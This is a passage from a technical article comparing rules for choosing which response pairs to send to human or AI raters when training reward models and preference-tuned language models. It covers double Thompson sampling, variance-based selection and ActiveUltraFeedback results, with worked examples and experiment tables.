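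Reward centring removes the error here, because it pulls both heads to 0.25 and −0.25. It can't remove the error in general, because heads may also disagree about a feature that several responses share. Suppose A and B are both long answers, and a short answer C has a reward of 0 under both heads. Head 1 gives long answers higher rewards than short ones, and head 2 gives them lower rewards. The rewards for A and B are the same as before, but now the disagreement is real because it affects how A and B compare with C.

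With joint draws, head 1 picks A and head 2 picks C, so the rater always compares A with C. That is the right comparison because it shows whether people want a long answer. With separate draws, A comes first with probability 0.50, B with 0.31 and C with 0.19. After the redraws, 54% of the comparisons are between A and B, on which the heads already agree, and 30% are between A and C. Shifting each head's three rewards to average zero helps, but 26% of the comparisons would still be between A and B.

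Melikidze and colleagues call their rule double Thompson sampling, but its results aren't a direct test of the rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues used. *RewardUQ*'s intervals have a similar weakness. The intervals for A and B in the table above would overlap, so the prediction would count as unconfident even though the heads agree on it exactly.

The fault is easy to detect because a joint draw can select only responses that some head ranks first, except when it falls back on a random opponent. In the three-response example, separate draws put B in 70% of the pairs even though no head ranks B first.

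### When every head makes the same mistake

Disagreement between heads doesn't measure errors they all share. Suppose the heads score A above B by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that about one head in 160 ranks B higher. Now suppose the backbone adds an error that is the same for every head, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that B is really better is then about 18%. Adding heads would make the average steadier but wouldn't reduce the shared error.

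If the embeddings barely reflect a subtle slip in a calculation, for example, every head will score the better-written answer higher. Because the heads agree, double Thompson sampling would be unlikely to send the pair to a rater, so the reward model could still misjudge such pairs after a lot of labelling.

Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining caused their poor results, because all their ensemble members started from one language model and stayed close to it. They did not test this explanation, but suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles that shared pretraining. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, but their members still shared some errors, which the language models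 learned to exploit.

But shared pretraining can't fully explain the 2022 failure. Dwaracherla and colleagues' ten heads shared a frozen backbone, so they had even less room to differ than Gleave and Irving's ensemble members, yet they still reduced the number of labels needed. Sharing a backbone seems to limit what an ensemble can detect, but its disagreement can still be useful.

Shared errors do more damage when the ensemble also supplies labels. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use it that way to reduce the number of questions for the rater. Each head votes for its top-ranked response, and the vote entropy of the prompt is

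−(sum over responses of v ln v)

where v is the share of votes a response receives. Three votes for A, one for B and one for C give 0.95, and a unanimous vote gives 0. In each batch, the prompts with high entropy go to the rater. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about, and the language model trains on that label. If all the heads are wrong about such a pair, the language model learns the mistake directly.

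Singhal and colleagues keep these labels out of the reward model's training, because an ensemble that learned from its own predictions would gradually corrupt its posterior. But their threshold is relative to the batch. If the heads had collapsed and voted unanimously on every prompt, no prompt would exceed the threshold, so no prompts would go to raters and the ensemble would get no new data to help it recover. Anyone using vote entropy should therefore track its absolute level, after removing near-identical responses, which can split the vote without real disagreement.

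### Checks before paying raters

A few hundred held-out comparisons, each judged by several people, can reveal most of these faults. The pairs should be chosen at random, because pairs selected by the ensemble would over-represent cases where its predictions are already uncertain.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the ensemble's ordinary loss with that of a single head trained without an anchor | The ensemble is clearly worse | The anchor is too strong, or training stopped too early |
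| Compare their dyadic joint losses, using the repeated human labels | The ensemble is no better | The heads have collapsed |
| The same comparison | The ensemble is worse | The spread is too wide, or the heads link unrelated comparisons |
| Add a different constant to each head's rewards, then select pairs again with the same random seed | The pairs change | The rule draws each reward separately |
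| Count the different top-ranked responses with 10 heads and with 100 | The count rises steeply | Ten heads are too few |
| Count them on a subject with no labels | Nearly all the heads agree | The heads are too similar |
| Check human choices where all the heads confidently agree | People choose the favourite less often than predicted | The heads share an error |

The last check needs enough comparisons to be convincing. If the heads agree on a probability of 0.9, 200 comparisons measure the true rate to within about 4 percentage points, so a result of 80% would be a clear warning.

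A developer can then run both the whole selection loop and random selection with a simulated rater, and see whether the loop needs fewer labels. This is the only check that tests the ensemble and the selection rule together, and it should measure the developer's final goal, such as the win rate of best-of-N responses. The simulated rater should have a different backbone from the heads, because a rater with the same backbone would tend to make the same mistakes, and the trial run would hide them.

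## Choosing the second response for a different purpose

Double Thompson sampling compares two responses that could each be the best available. This suits a live service, where customers need good answers. A developer who pays raters can instead choose a weaker second response if that comparison provides more information for training the reward model.

Liu and colleagues use one algorithm for both live services and paid labelling. It always chooses the first response with a Thompson draw. For a live service, it chooses the second with further draws, as in double Thompson sampling. For paid labelling, it chooses the candidate whose chance of beating the first response is most uncertain. The maximum-variance rule instead chooses both responses by uncertainty.

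### The most uncertain pair

The maximum-variance rule sends the rater the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across heads. Asghari and colleagues apply it with 100 heads to all 120 possible pairs of 16 candidate responses.

In the five-head example, the heads put C's chance of beating D at 0.80, 0.99, 0.31, 0.88 and 0.35. The average is 0.67. Adding up the squared distances from that average and dividing by four (one less than the number of heads) gives a variance of 0.098. The other pairs vary less:

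| Pair | Lowest and highest prediction that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.009 |
| A and C | 0.38 to 0.87 | 0.041 |
| A and D | 0.69 to 0.98 | 0.019 |
| B and C | 0.29 to 0.85 | 0.052 |
| B and D | 0.55 to 0.98 | 0.039 |
| C and D | 0.31 to 0.99 | 0.098 |

The rule therefore picks C and D, which double Thompson sampling never compares.

The 2024 paper has a misprint in its algorithm for this rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues give the preference probability as one response's reward divided by the sum of the two rewards. Head 2 gives C a reward of 2.4 and D a reward of −2.0, so C's chance of winning would be 2.4/0.4, or 6. Their training loss uses the exponential form, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, so the mistake may only be in the printed algorithm.

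Comparing C with D can indirectly help find the best response. Only heads 3 and 5 score D above C, and both rank A first. If the rater picks D, Bayes' rule raises A's chance of being best from 0.60 to 0.92. Comparing A with B, the pair that double Thompson sampling picks 45% of the time, would move that chance from 0.60 to only 0.65 or 0.54. With just five heads, the link between D and A is probably a coincidence. In a large ensemble it could be real, for instance if A and D shared a style that C lacks.

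The rule also avoids near-identical responses, which can take up many of double Thompson sampling's comparisons. Asghari and colleagues show this with a reading-comprehension question about a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The lowest-variance pair consisted of two sentences that said the same thing in almost the same words. The responses in the highest-variance pair also reached that conclusion, but supported it with different reasoning. The heads used for these examples had not yet been trained on any labels, so the rule can distinguish paraphrases from different answers starting with the first batch.

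Its weakness is that a pair can have a large variance even when its winner is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) make this objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* to methods that choose pairs only by the size of the uncertainty. They want a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair, and more labels on a pair help little once its winner is clear. In the table, the pair A and D has twice the variance of the pair A and B, but all five heads rank A above D, while head 4 ranks A and B differently from the others.

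Zhao and Jun would rather collect labels on near-ties, but these take many labels to resolve when raters are noisy. If raters prefer A to B 57% of the time, it takes about 200 labels on that pair to be reasonably sure that raters aren't evenly split. The reward model can also learn from similar pairs, so it needs fewer labels on that pair in practice. Still, a developer who only wants good responses may not care much which of two near-equals wins.

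### A likely winner against an uncertain opponent

The Thompson-then-variance rule combines the two approaches. It comes from *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), a paper on finding the best setting of a system when people can only say which of two settings they prefer. Applied to language models, the rule works as follows.

1. Draw a head at random and take the response it ranks highest.
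2. For each other candidate, compute the variance across all heads of the probability that the first response beats it.
3. Take the candidate with the largest variance as the opponent.

González and colleagues call this dueling-Thompson sampling. The name is easy to confuse with double Thompson sampling, and papers abbreviate both to DTS.

In the five-head example, the first draw picks A with probability 0.6, and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Based on the variances in the table, A and B are each paired with C, and C is paired with D. The rater therefore always sees C, which could be excellent or mediocre, and never compares A with B.

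The next table shows how good the responses in each comparison would be, using each response's average reward across the heads.

| Rule | Pairs the rater sees | Average reward of the responses shown |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B 45%, A and C 45%, B and C 10% | 1.57 |
| Thompson-then-variance | A and C 60%, B and C 20%, C and D 20% | 1.12 |
| Two candidates at random | all six pairs equally often | 1.00 |
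| Maximum variance | always C and D | 0.18 |

Double Thompson sampling would serve a customer much better than Thompson-then-variance, which is only slightly better than a random pair for this purpose because the second response it chooses is often poor.

González and colleagues tested their rule on four standard mathematical functions with one or two inputs, using simulated comparisons. Each run started with 5 random comparisons and then added 200 more. Over 20 runs per function, Thompson-then-variance was consistently the best of the methods they compared. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave reasonable results but tended to do worse on the functions with two inputs, where there was more space to cover.

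The size of the candidate set may matter in a similar way for language models. The maximum-variance rule fell behind in the Gemini Nano experiment with 100 candidates per prompt, while Asghari and colleagues got good results from it with 16. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither team tested this by varying the number of candidates.

### Probabilities or reward differences

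The variance in step 2 has to be the variance of a probability. If a developer uses the variance of the difference in rewards instead, the rule can choose a different opponent.

Across the five heads, A's lead over D ranges from 0.8 to 3.9, with a variance of 1.92. The variance of A's lead over C is only 0.89, so a rule based on the variance of reward differences would match A with D. But raters would choose almost the same way whether A leads by 3 or by 3.9, since A's chance of winning rises only from 0.95 to 0.98. The Bradley–Terry formula flattens out at large differences, so converting rewards to probabilities removes most of this irrelevant disagreement among the heads.

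The two versions are easy to mix up. Singhal and colleagues use Thompson-then-variance to choose the comparisons they send to the rater. Their text describes the second response as the one whose preference against the first varies most, but their printed algorithm uses the variance of the reward difference.

They also filter out near-ties. For each head, they compute the entropy of the predicted choice, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. They exclude the pair if the average over heads is above 0.6. This would rule out A and B, whose average is 0.67. It would keep C and D, at 0.44, because most heads predict a fairly clear winner, even though they disagree about which response it is.

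Removing the filter made little difference in their experiment. The two versions learned at about the same rate for most of training, and the filtered one had a small lead in the second half. However, their simulated rater always picked the response with the higher score, so even near-ties got consistent labels. A filter meant to avoid noisy labels could well help more with human raters. It could also do harm early in training, because a head's entropy is above 0.6 whenever its two rewards differ by less than about 0.9. If the heads start with small outputs, the filter would exclude nearly every pair.

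### Good responses now or a good model later

Liu and colleagues compared the three rules on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and an ensemble of 20 heads during data collection. They ran each rule three times, with 20 candidate responses per prompt and a larger reward model as the rater.

They measured one win rate for the responses shown to the rater during collection and another for the latest language model's responses to held-out prompts. During collection, two Thompson draws gave the best responses and the most uncertain pairs gave the worst, in line with the averages in the five-head example. But on the held-out prompts, Thompson-then-variance produced the best model, the most uncertain pairs the second best, and two Thompson draws the worst.

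Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the last result. Double Thompson sampling always picks two responses of similarly high quality, so it explores less. Such pairs also give the language model a weaker training signal, because the gradients of its loss are smaller.

The ranking seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that double Thompson sampling ended up far ahead of the maximum-variance rule. But their labels trained only a reward model, so small gradients in the language model couldn't hurt the results. Liu and colleagues used the same pairs to train both models. Both results can hold if pairs of strong responses help find the best candidate but are bad for training a language model directly.

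Two details of the experiment limit what it shows about the rules. Liu and colleagues chose the most uncertain pairs by the variance of the reward difference, whereas Thompson-then-variance used the variance of the probability, so part of the gap between those rules could come from the choice of scale. Their simulated rater also had no noise, so it always picked the better of two close responses, where people would choose almost at random. This probably made double Thompson sampling look better than it would with human raters.

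The experiment covers one small model and one task, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The difference between the two win rates is more likely to hold, because a rule that favors high rewards should give better responses during collection than one that ignores them.

### Top-two sampling

Bandit researchers had faced a similar problem with ordinary Thompson sampling. In best-arm identification, a learner measures options one at a time and aims only to name the best one at the end. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, points out that Thompson sampling is slow at this because it spends almost all its measurements on the option that already looks best. Once an option has a 95% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling measures it 95% of the time, which leaves 5% of the measurements for checking whether any rival is better.

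Russo's remedy is top-two Thompson sampling. The learner draws a sample from the posterior and picks the option that is best under that sample, then redraws until a different option is best. It flips a coin to decide which of the two to measure. With a fair coin, the best option eventually gets half of the measurements and the other options share the rest.

Russo proves that the posterior probability of any other option being best then shrinks exponentially, with an exponent at least half as large as that of the best possible method. In the long run, a learner with a fair coin therefore needs at most about twice as many measurements as that method. With the right bias for the coin, the learner matches the best possible method in the long run.

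Double Thompson sampling for language models uses the same redrawing step, but a rater compares the two options, so no coin is needed. This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' arguments. They cite Russo for the claim that two Thompson draws can be slow to identify the best response, because the algorithm may keep trying responses even when there is little doubt that they are good but not the best. But Russo criticizes Thompson sampling without forced redraws, so the criticism applies better to Wu and Liu's original algorithm, which can compare an option with itself, than to the version Liu and colleagues tested.

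Russo's guarantee, like Wu and Liu's, assumes a fixed set of options, so it doesn't extend to language models either. The main evidence against using double Thompson sampling for paid labelling is therefore the Reddit experiment.

Later work suggests that the second choice matters more than the first. In *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022) call the two options the leader and the challenger. They prove that the leader can be the option with the best average so far instead of a Thompson draw. Exploration can then come from the choice of challenger.

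In the five-head example, choosing the leader by its average would always select A, and A's most uncertain opponent would always be C. This rule would never compare C with D, a match that makes up a fifth of the pairs under Thompson-then-variance. No proof covers this combination, because Jourdan and colleagues, like Russo, study options that the learner measures one at a time.

*Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives some reason to doubt that the initial Thompson draw is worth keeping. It compared nine rules on several optimization problems, with 80 comparisons per run and 40 runs per problem. The rule from González and colleagues came fourth, Maximally Uncertain Challenge tied for first, and random selection came last. These were small numerical problems, so the results are weak evidence about language models, but the alternative would be easy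 to test.

### Mixing strong and uncertain opponents

A developer doesn't have to choose between a strong opponent and an uncertain one. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give each possible opponent a score for both qualities and combine them:

score = α × (standardized strength) + (1 − α) × (standardized variance)

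Standardizing subtracts the average over the candidates and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the variance and the strength on the same scale. The variance is the same as in Thompson-then-variance, so α = 0 gives that rule. The strength comes from a softmax over predicted scores, much like Boltzmann exploration, and α = 1 uses strength alone. In every case, the first response is the one with the highest reward in a draw from the posterior.

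If the first response is A and we measure an opponent's strength by its average chance of beating A, the strengths are 0.43 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.13 for D. B is the strongest opponent, but C is the most uncertain. C has the highest combined score until α reaches about 0.64, and B has the highest after that.

Cercola and colleagues used the Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble. They applied it only to the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters, so the matrix it needs has only about 260,000 entries. The language model and the reward model were both built from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which is very small by current standards. The prompts came from a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and another reward model acted as the rater. They updated the reward model being trained after every 200 labels. The baseline sent the rater two randomly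 sampled responses.

They measured how often the trained reward model predicted the rater's choice on unseen prompts.

| Selection rule | Accuracy after 1,400 labels (three runs) | Accuracy after 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (variance only) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (strength only) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
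| Random pair | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every value of α beat random selection at both sizes. The best setting was ahead by 3.6 percentage points after 1,400 labels and by 8.6 points after 3,500.

The effect of α is much less certain. In the smaller test, all five settings were within 2 points of each other, and each accuracy had a standard error of about 2 points because the test used only 500 comparisons. The larger test more clearly favors strong opponents, but it was run only once. Its baseline also got slightly worse with two and a half times as many labels, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

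Cercola and colleagues also varied α on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization problem with a narrow, curved valley. Over 38 runs, their method reached the optimum with the fewest comparisons when α was 0.5. This is better evidence that a mixture can help, though the function had only two inputs.

They explain the shift toward strong opponents by saying that exploration helps less and less once the reward model is fairly accurate. The maximum-variance rule did well early in the Gemini Nano experiment, which fits this explanation. Both results suggest starting with uncertain opponents and moving to strong ones as labels accumulate. Neither team tried such a schedule, although Cercola and colleagues mention an adaptive balance as future work.

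That schedule might not suit a developer who also trains the language model on the selected pairs, because strong opponents did worst in the Reddit experiment. Cercola and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy, so their results don't show whether it would.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

The rules differ in the demands they place on the uncertainty estimate as well as in their purpose.

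| Rule | Purpose | What it needs from the uncertainty estimate | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Learning from customers while giving them good answers | Joint draws, and enough heads to include unlikely winners | Compares two responses that are nearly the same |
| Maximum variance | Improving the reward model as a whole, especially early on | An accurate spread for every pair | Spends labels on responses that nobody would choose |
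| Thompson-then-variance | Paid labelling to train a better model | Joint draws, and an accurate spread for each comparison with the first response | Picks a poor opponent because the heads disagree about it |
| Mixture of strength and variance | Paid labelling when the developer can tune α in simulation | The same as Thompson-then-variance, plus reliable average predictions | The best α may change as labels accumulate |

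## When two strong responses make a weak training pair

Double Thompson sampling had its worst result in ActiveUltraFeedback, the data-collection pipeline that Melikidze and colleagues presented in 2026. Models trained on the pairs that double Thompson sampling chose did worse than models trained on random pairs. A variant that matches a good response with a bad one did far better than either.

### Thirty writers and one judge

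The roughly 60,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote one response, so the candidates varied widely in quality. The 20-head ensemble scored all 30 responses, a selection rule chose two, and a large model, Qwen 3 235B, judged them in place of a human rater.

The judge rated each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, each time with a single digit from 1 to 5. Instead of using that digit, Melikidze and colleagues averaged all five digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a response could score 4.7. The response with the higher average over the four qualities won. This eliminated ties, which plain digits had produced in 15% of test pairs. When the judge reasoned before answering, it put so much probability on one digit that the finer scores were lost, and its agreement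 with UltraFeedback's existing labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

Melikidze and colleagues used the ensemble only to choose pairs. Once they had applied a rule to all the prompts, they trained two new models on the resulting dataset, both starting from Tülu 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One was an ordinary reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that requires picking the best of several responses. The other was a language model trained with DPO, which they tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), precise instructions (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2).

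### Worse than random pairs

Before this training, the model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains over those scores, along with the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses.

| Selection rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.522 | 3.564 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
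| Double Thompson sampling | 4.855 | 4.584 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.864 | 4.683 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Maximum variance | 3.666 | 3.156 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Reversed variant | 4.752 | 1.968 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.705 | 2.113 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst | 4.925 | 1.605 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 4.549 | 2.924 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating its toughest opponent, then pairs the two. The maximum-variance rule here uses confidence bounds instead of the variance across heads. "Judge's best and worst" requires the judge to score all 30 candidates. The fixed pair needs no judge because it always ranks the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model above the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

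Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the four benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. Double Thompson sampling scored lower than random selection by more than these thresholds on both measures. It also scored lower on both with three other prompt collections, the largest with 272,000 prompts, although one of the RewardBench 2 differences was only 0.004. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, since every rule that used the ensemble got the same search over its settings and random selection had no such settings to tune.

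### Why close pairs teach little

Double Thompson sampling found good responses. Even its losers averaged 4.584, higher than the average for winners of random pairs. But its winners and losers differed by only 0.27 points, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for the reversed variant.

When two responses are that close, a small error by the judge can reverse the label. Suppose the judge's score for a response is typically off by 0.3, which makes the difference between two scores typically off by 0.42. The judge then picks the better response only 74% of the time if the true scores differ by 0.27, but is practically never wrong if they differ by 2.78. Human raters would probably mislabel even more of the close pairs.

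A close pair also tells a reward model less when the label is an honest Bradley–Terry choice. Suppose the reward depends on one feature of a response, and the model has to learn how much that feature matters. If the true weight is 1, two responses whose features differ by Δ also differ in reward by Δ. The formula behind the Laplace approximation then gives the information in one label as

p(1 − p)Δ²

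where p is the probability that the better response wins. This comes to 0.022 when Δ is 0.3. It peaks at 0.44 when Δ is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time, then falls to 0.09 when Δ is 6, because the outcome is almost certain in advance. One comparison at the peak is worth twenty at 0.3. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, likewise recommend pairs with moderate reward differences, along with broad coverage of the kinds of response a reward model might meet.

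Label errors can't fully explain the DPO results. With the same assumed error, the judge would be right 99% of the time on a pair with random selection's average gap of 0.96. Many random pairs are closer than that, but reversed pairs produced almost three times the gain of random selection. DPO teaches a model the direction from the losing response to the winning one, and a larger gap may make that direction clearer.

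In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference can matter more than the quality of either response. They demonstrate it with a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered its average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81, even though both responses in each pair had fewer headings than the model's original average.

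They then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's response as the winner. The trained model improved more as the gap between the two models' average scores widened, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. Only two datasets made the trained model worse, and in both the winner came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the loser from a model with 32 billion or 14 billion. During training, the probabilities of the winner and loser both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because the model learns to avoid good behaviour.

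Double Thompson sampling produced a similar dataset, in which both responses came mostly from recent, large models, while the trained model had 8 billion parameters. However, the threshold of 0.55 doesn't carry over to the judge scores in ActiveUltraFeedback. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality within one pair. Geng and colleagues measured the gap between models, which is zero if the two are equally good. The scores in the table measure the gap within pairs, which is positive even when the models are equally good, because the winner is always the response with the higher judge score.

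The gap explains the reward-model results less well. The maximum-variance rule chose pairs with a smaller gap than random selection did, but the reward model trained on them scored slightly higher. Those pairs came disproportionately from small, older models, whose responses vary in quality. Double Thompson sampling mostly collected comparisons between excellent responses, which give a new reward model little evidence about what makes a response bad. The fixed Qwen pair had a wide gap and produced by far the worst reward model. For training reward models, a wide range of responses seems to matter at least as much as the gap.

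### The best against the worst

Melikidze and colleagues call their variant double reversed Thompson sampling. It uses one posterior draw to pick the best response and a second to pick the worst. If both draws give the same response, it repeats the second draw, with the usual random fallback.

In the five-head example, A ranks highest under three heads, and B and C under one each. D ranks lowest under heads 1, 2 and 4, and C under heads 3 and 5. With joint draws, the variant picks A and D with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and A and C with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. When the first draw picks C, the second must eventually pick D, so C and D have probability 0.20 as a pair. The remaining pairs are B and D, with probability 0.12, and B and C, with probability 0.08.

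Unlike ordinary double Thompson sampling, this rule never compares A with B, and it includes D in 68% of its pairs. Based on the average rewards across heads, the expected gap within a pair rises from 0.73 to 1.73. The average reward of the responses also falls from 1.57 to 0.81, so this would be a poor rule for collecting choices from customers.

DeltaUCB selects for a large gap without random draws. It gives each response an upper and a lower bound, β standard deviations above and below its average reward, and picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. With β = 1 in the five-head example, A's upper bound is 2.06 and D's lower bound is −1.77, so the rule picks A and D. With β = 2, C's upper bound exceeds A's and the rule picks C and D, the pair with the greatest variance. A larger β therefore favors pairs whose gap is uncertain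 but could be wide over pairs whose gap is probably wide. The best β was 2 for training the language model and 1 for training the reward model.

### How large the saving is

Melikidze and colleagues say their methods match or beat earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. That figure applies to DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the reversed variant or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, which is only a third less data.

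The gains in the main results are also somewhat high. Repeating the reversed variant with five random seeds gave average gains of +0.114 on the four benchmarks and +0.277 on RewardBench 2, down from +0.127 and +0.312. The DPO advantage over random pairs remains large, but the reward-model advantage disappears. Random pairs gained +0.278 on RewardBench 2, though that figure comes from the main comparison and not from a repeat over five seeds. Part of the drop may come from choosing the ensemble's settings by performance on the same benchmarks.

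About half of the reversed variant's average DPO gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where scores moved far more than on the other benchmarks. The methods rank in the same order without it, with average gains on the other three benchmarks of 0.083 for the reversed variant, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling.

It is more awkward that the fixed Qwen pair did better still under DPO with no labels. A developer who wants to use DPO on common tasks might not need a rater. But a fixed pair can teach the wrong lesson, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model uses a stylistic feature in a share p of its responses and the other in a share q, guessing the winner from that feature alone succeeds with probability

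1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, guessing from bullet points alone which response came from the larger model is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't remove this shortcut. Drawing pairs from many models weakens it, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes loses.

Curci and colleagues trained six small models on pairs from two fixed Qwen models. Three of the six got worse, while pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge improved all six on average. This result conflicts with the fixed pair's high DPO score in ActiveUltraFeedback, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The reversed variant might have a milder form of the same problem. It draws on all 30 models, but its rejected responses probably come mostly from the weakest ones, so their style may identify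 them as rejected.

### Other ways of training on the same pairs

Double Thompson sampling looked better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other methods for training a language model directly on comparisons.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Reversed variant | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
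| Fixed Qwen pair | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |

Thompson sampling's lead over random pairs under IPO is too small to mean much, and it does clearly worse than them under SimPO. Its improvement over DPO also comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 0.480 with IPO and 0.536 with SimPO. Its instruction-following score dropped by 0.070 and 0.147, respectively. Across the other three benchmarks, it gained an average of 0.012 with IPO and lost an average of 0.041 with SimPO.

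Still, the close pairs evidently contained something to learn. Under DPO, all four of double Thompson sampling's benchmark gains were below 0.04, so the model may have hardly changed, which would fit Liu and colleagues' remark that similar responses produce small gradients. The team tuned each training method on UltraFeedback's original pairs, and settings that suit those pairs may change the model too little when the pairs are closer, though they did not test this.

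### When the whole pool is strong

The reversed variant can pick a pair with a wide gap only if the candidates include one. Melikidze and colleagues ran it on smaller pools of candidates and trained a model with DPO each time.

| Candidate pool | Average gain on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

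When the pool held only the 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, the reversed variant did about as badly as double Thompson sampling had with the full pool. Ten models of very different sizes gave most of the full pool's benefit with a third as many responses.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same problem. After an update to the judge and the pool of models writing the responses, training on the new preference data gave worse results than training on an older dataset. The paper attributes this to the small contrast between responses from mostly strong models. The remedy was to include weaker models for every prompt and to use the worst response as the loser.

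Looking for a wide reward gap may achieve little when the candidates all come from a single model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selected the prompts on which a language model was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implicit reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, this had no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and each round took about twenty times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability with one small model. The selection used a single estimate of the reward, so the result isn't a direct test of the reversed variant.

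### Squaring this with the tenfold saving

The DPO results don't contradict the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano, because that experiment trained only a reward model. The newer reward-model results are harder to reconcile with it, because double Thompson sampling also clearly lost to random pairs in those results, after clearly beating them in 2024.

The mixture of candidates is the best-supported explanation. ActiveUltraFeedback draws its candidates from 30 models, so two random responses often differ widely in quality, whereas two random responses from Gemini Nano come from the same model. Random selection therefore already provides useful contrast in ActiveUltraFeedback, and double Thompson sampling loses it. The pool test confirms that contrast matters for DPO, but it used only the reversed variant. Nobody has compared double Thompson sampling with random pairs on both kinds of pool with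 everything else held the same.

Results from an earlier version of the pipeline weaken this explanation. The poster *Active Learning for Sample-Efficient RLHF* (Schneider, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used 16 models with between 135 million and 72 billion parameters. This pool was also mixed, but double Thompson sampling beat random pairs by 0.631 to 0.573 on the original RewardBench. Its lead on instruction following, 0.705 to 0.695, was within the usual noise. The judge was cruder, giving each response a single overall score, and it agreed with the original UltraFeedback judge on only 44% of comparisons. The poster reports one result per method, so the reversal could come from the judge, the benchmark, the pool or chance.

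Drawing each candidate's reward separately is unlikely to be the main cause of double Thompson sampling's poor results, though it can waste comparisons on pairs that the heads already agree about. Schneider and colleagues also drew rewards separately, and double Thompson sampling won in their experiments. The reversed variant uses separate draws too. MaxMinLCB doesn't draw rewards at random, yet it did about as badly as double Thompson sampling. A run with joint draws would show how much separate draws hurt performance, but Melikidze and colleagues don't report one.

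The strong initial reward model is a conjectured explanation. ActiveUltraFeedback's ensemble used a backbone that had already learned from millions of comparisons, so its heads could probably recognize weak responses after a few batches. Double Thompson sampling would then compare only strong ones. The Gemini Nano ensemble started from a general language model, so it may have taken longer to recognize weak responses and collected more varied pairs in the meantime. Repeating ActiveUltraFeedback with a general language model as the backbone would test this.

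Training a new model on the data is also an untested explanation, but it seems the more plausible of the two. In the 2024 work, the ensemble that chose the pairs was also the reward model under test. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a new reward model was trained on the ensemble's pairs but lacked the knowledge in the ensemble's backbone. If the ensemble already scored a rambling answer as bad with little uncertainty, it would not select that comparison, so the new model was never trained on it.

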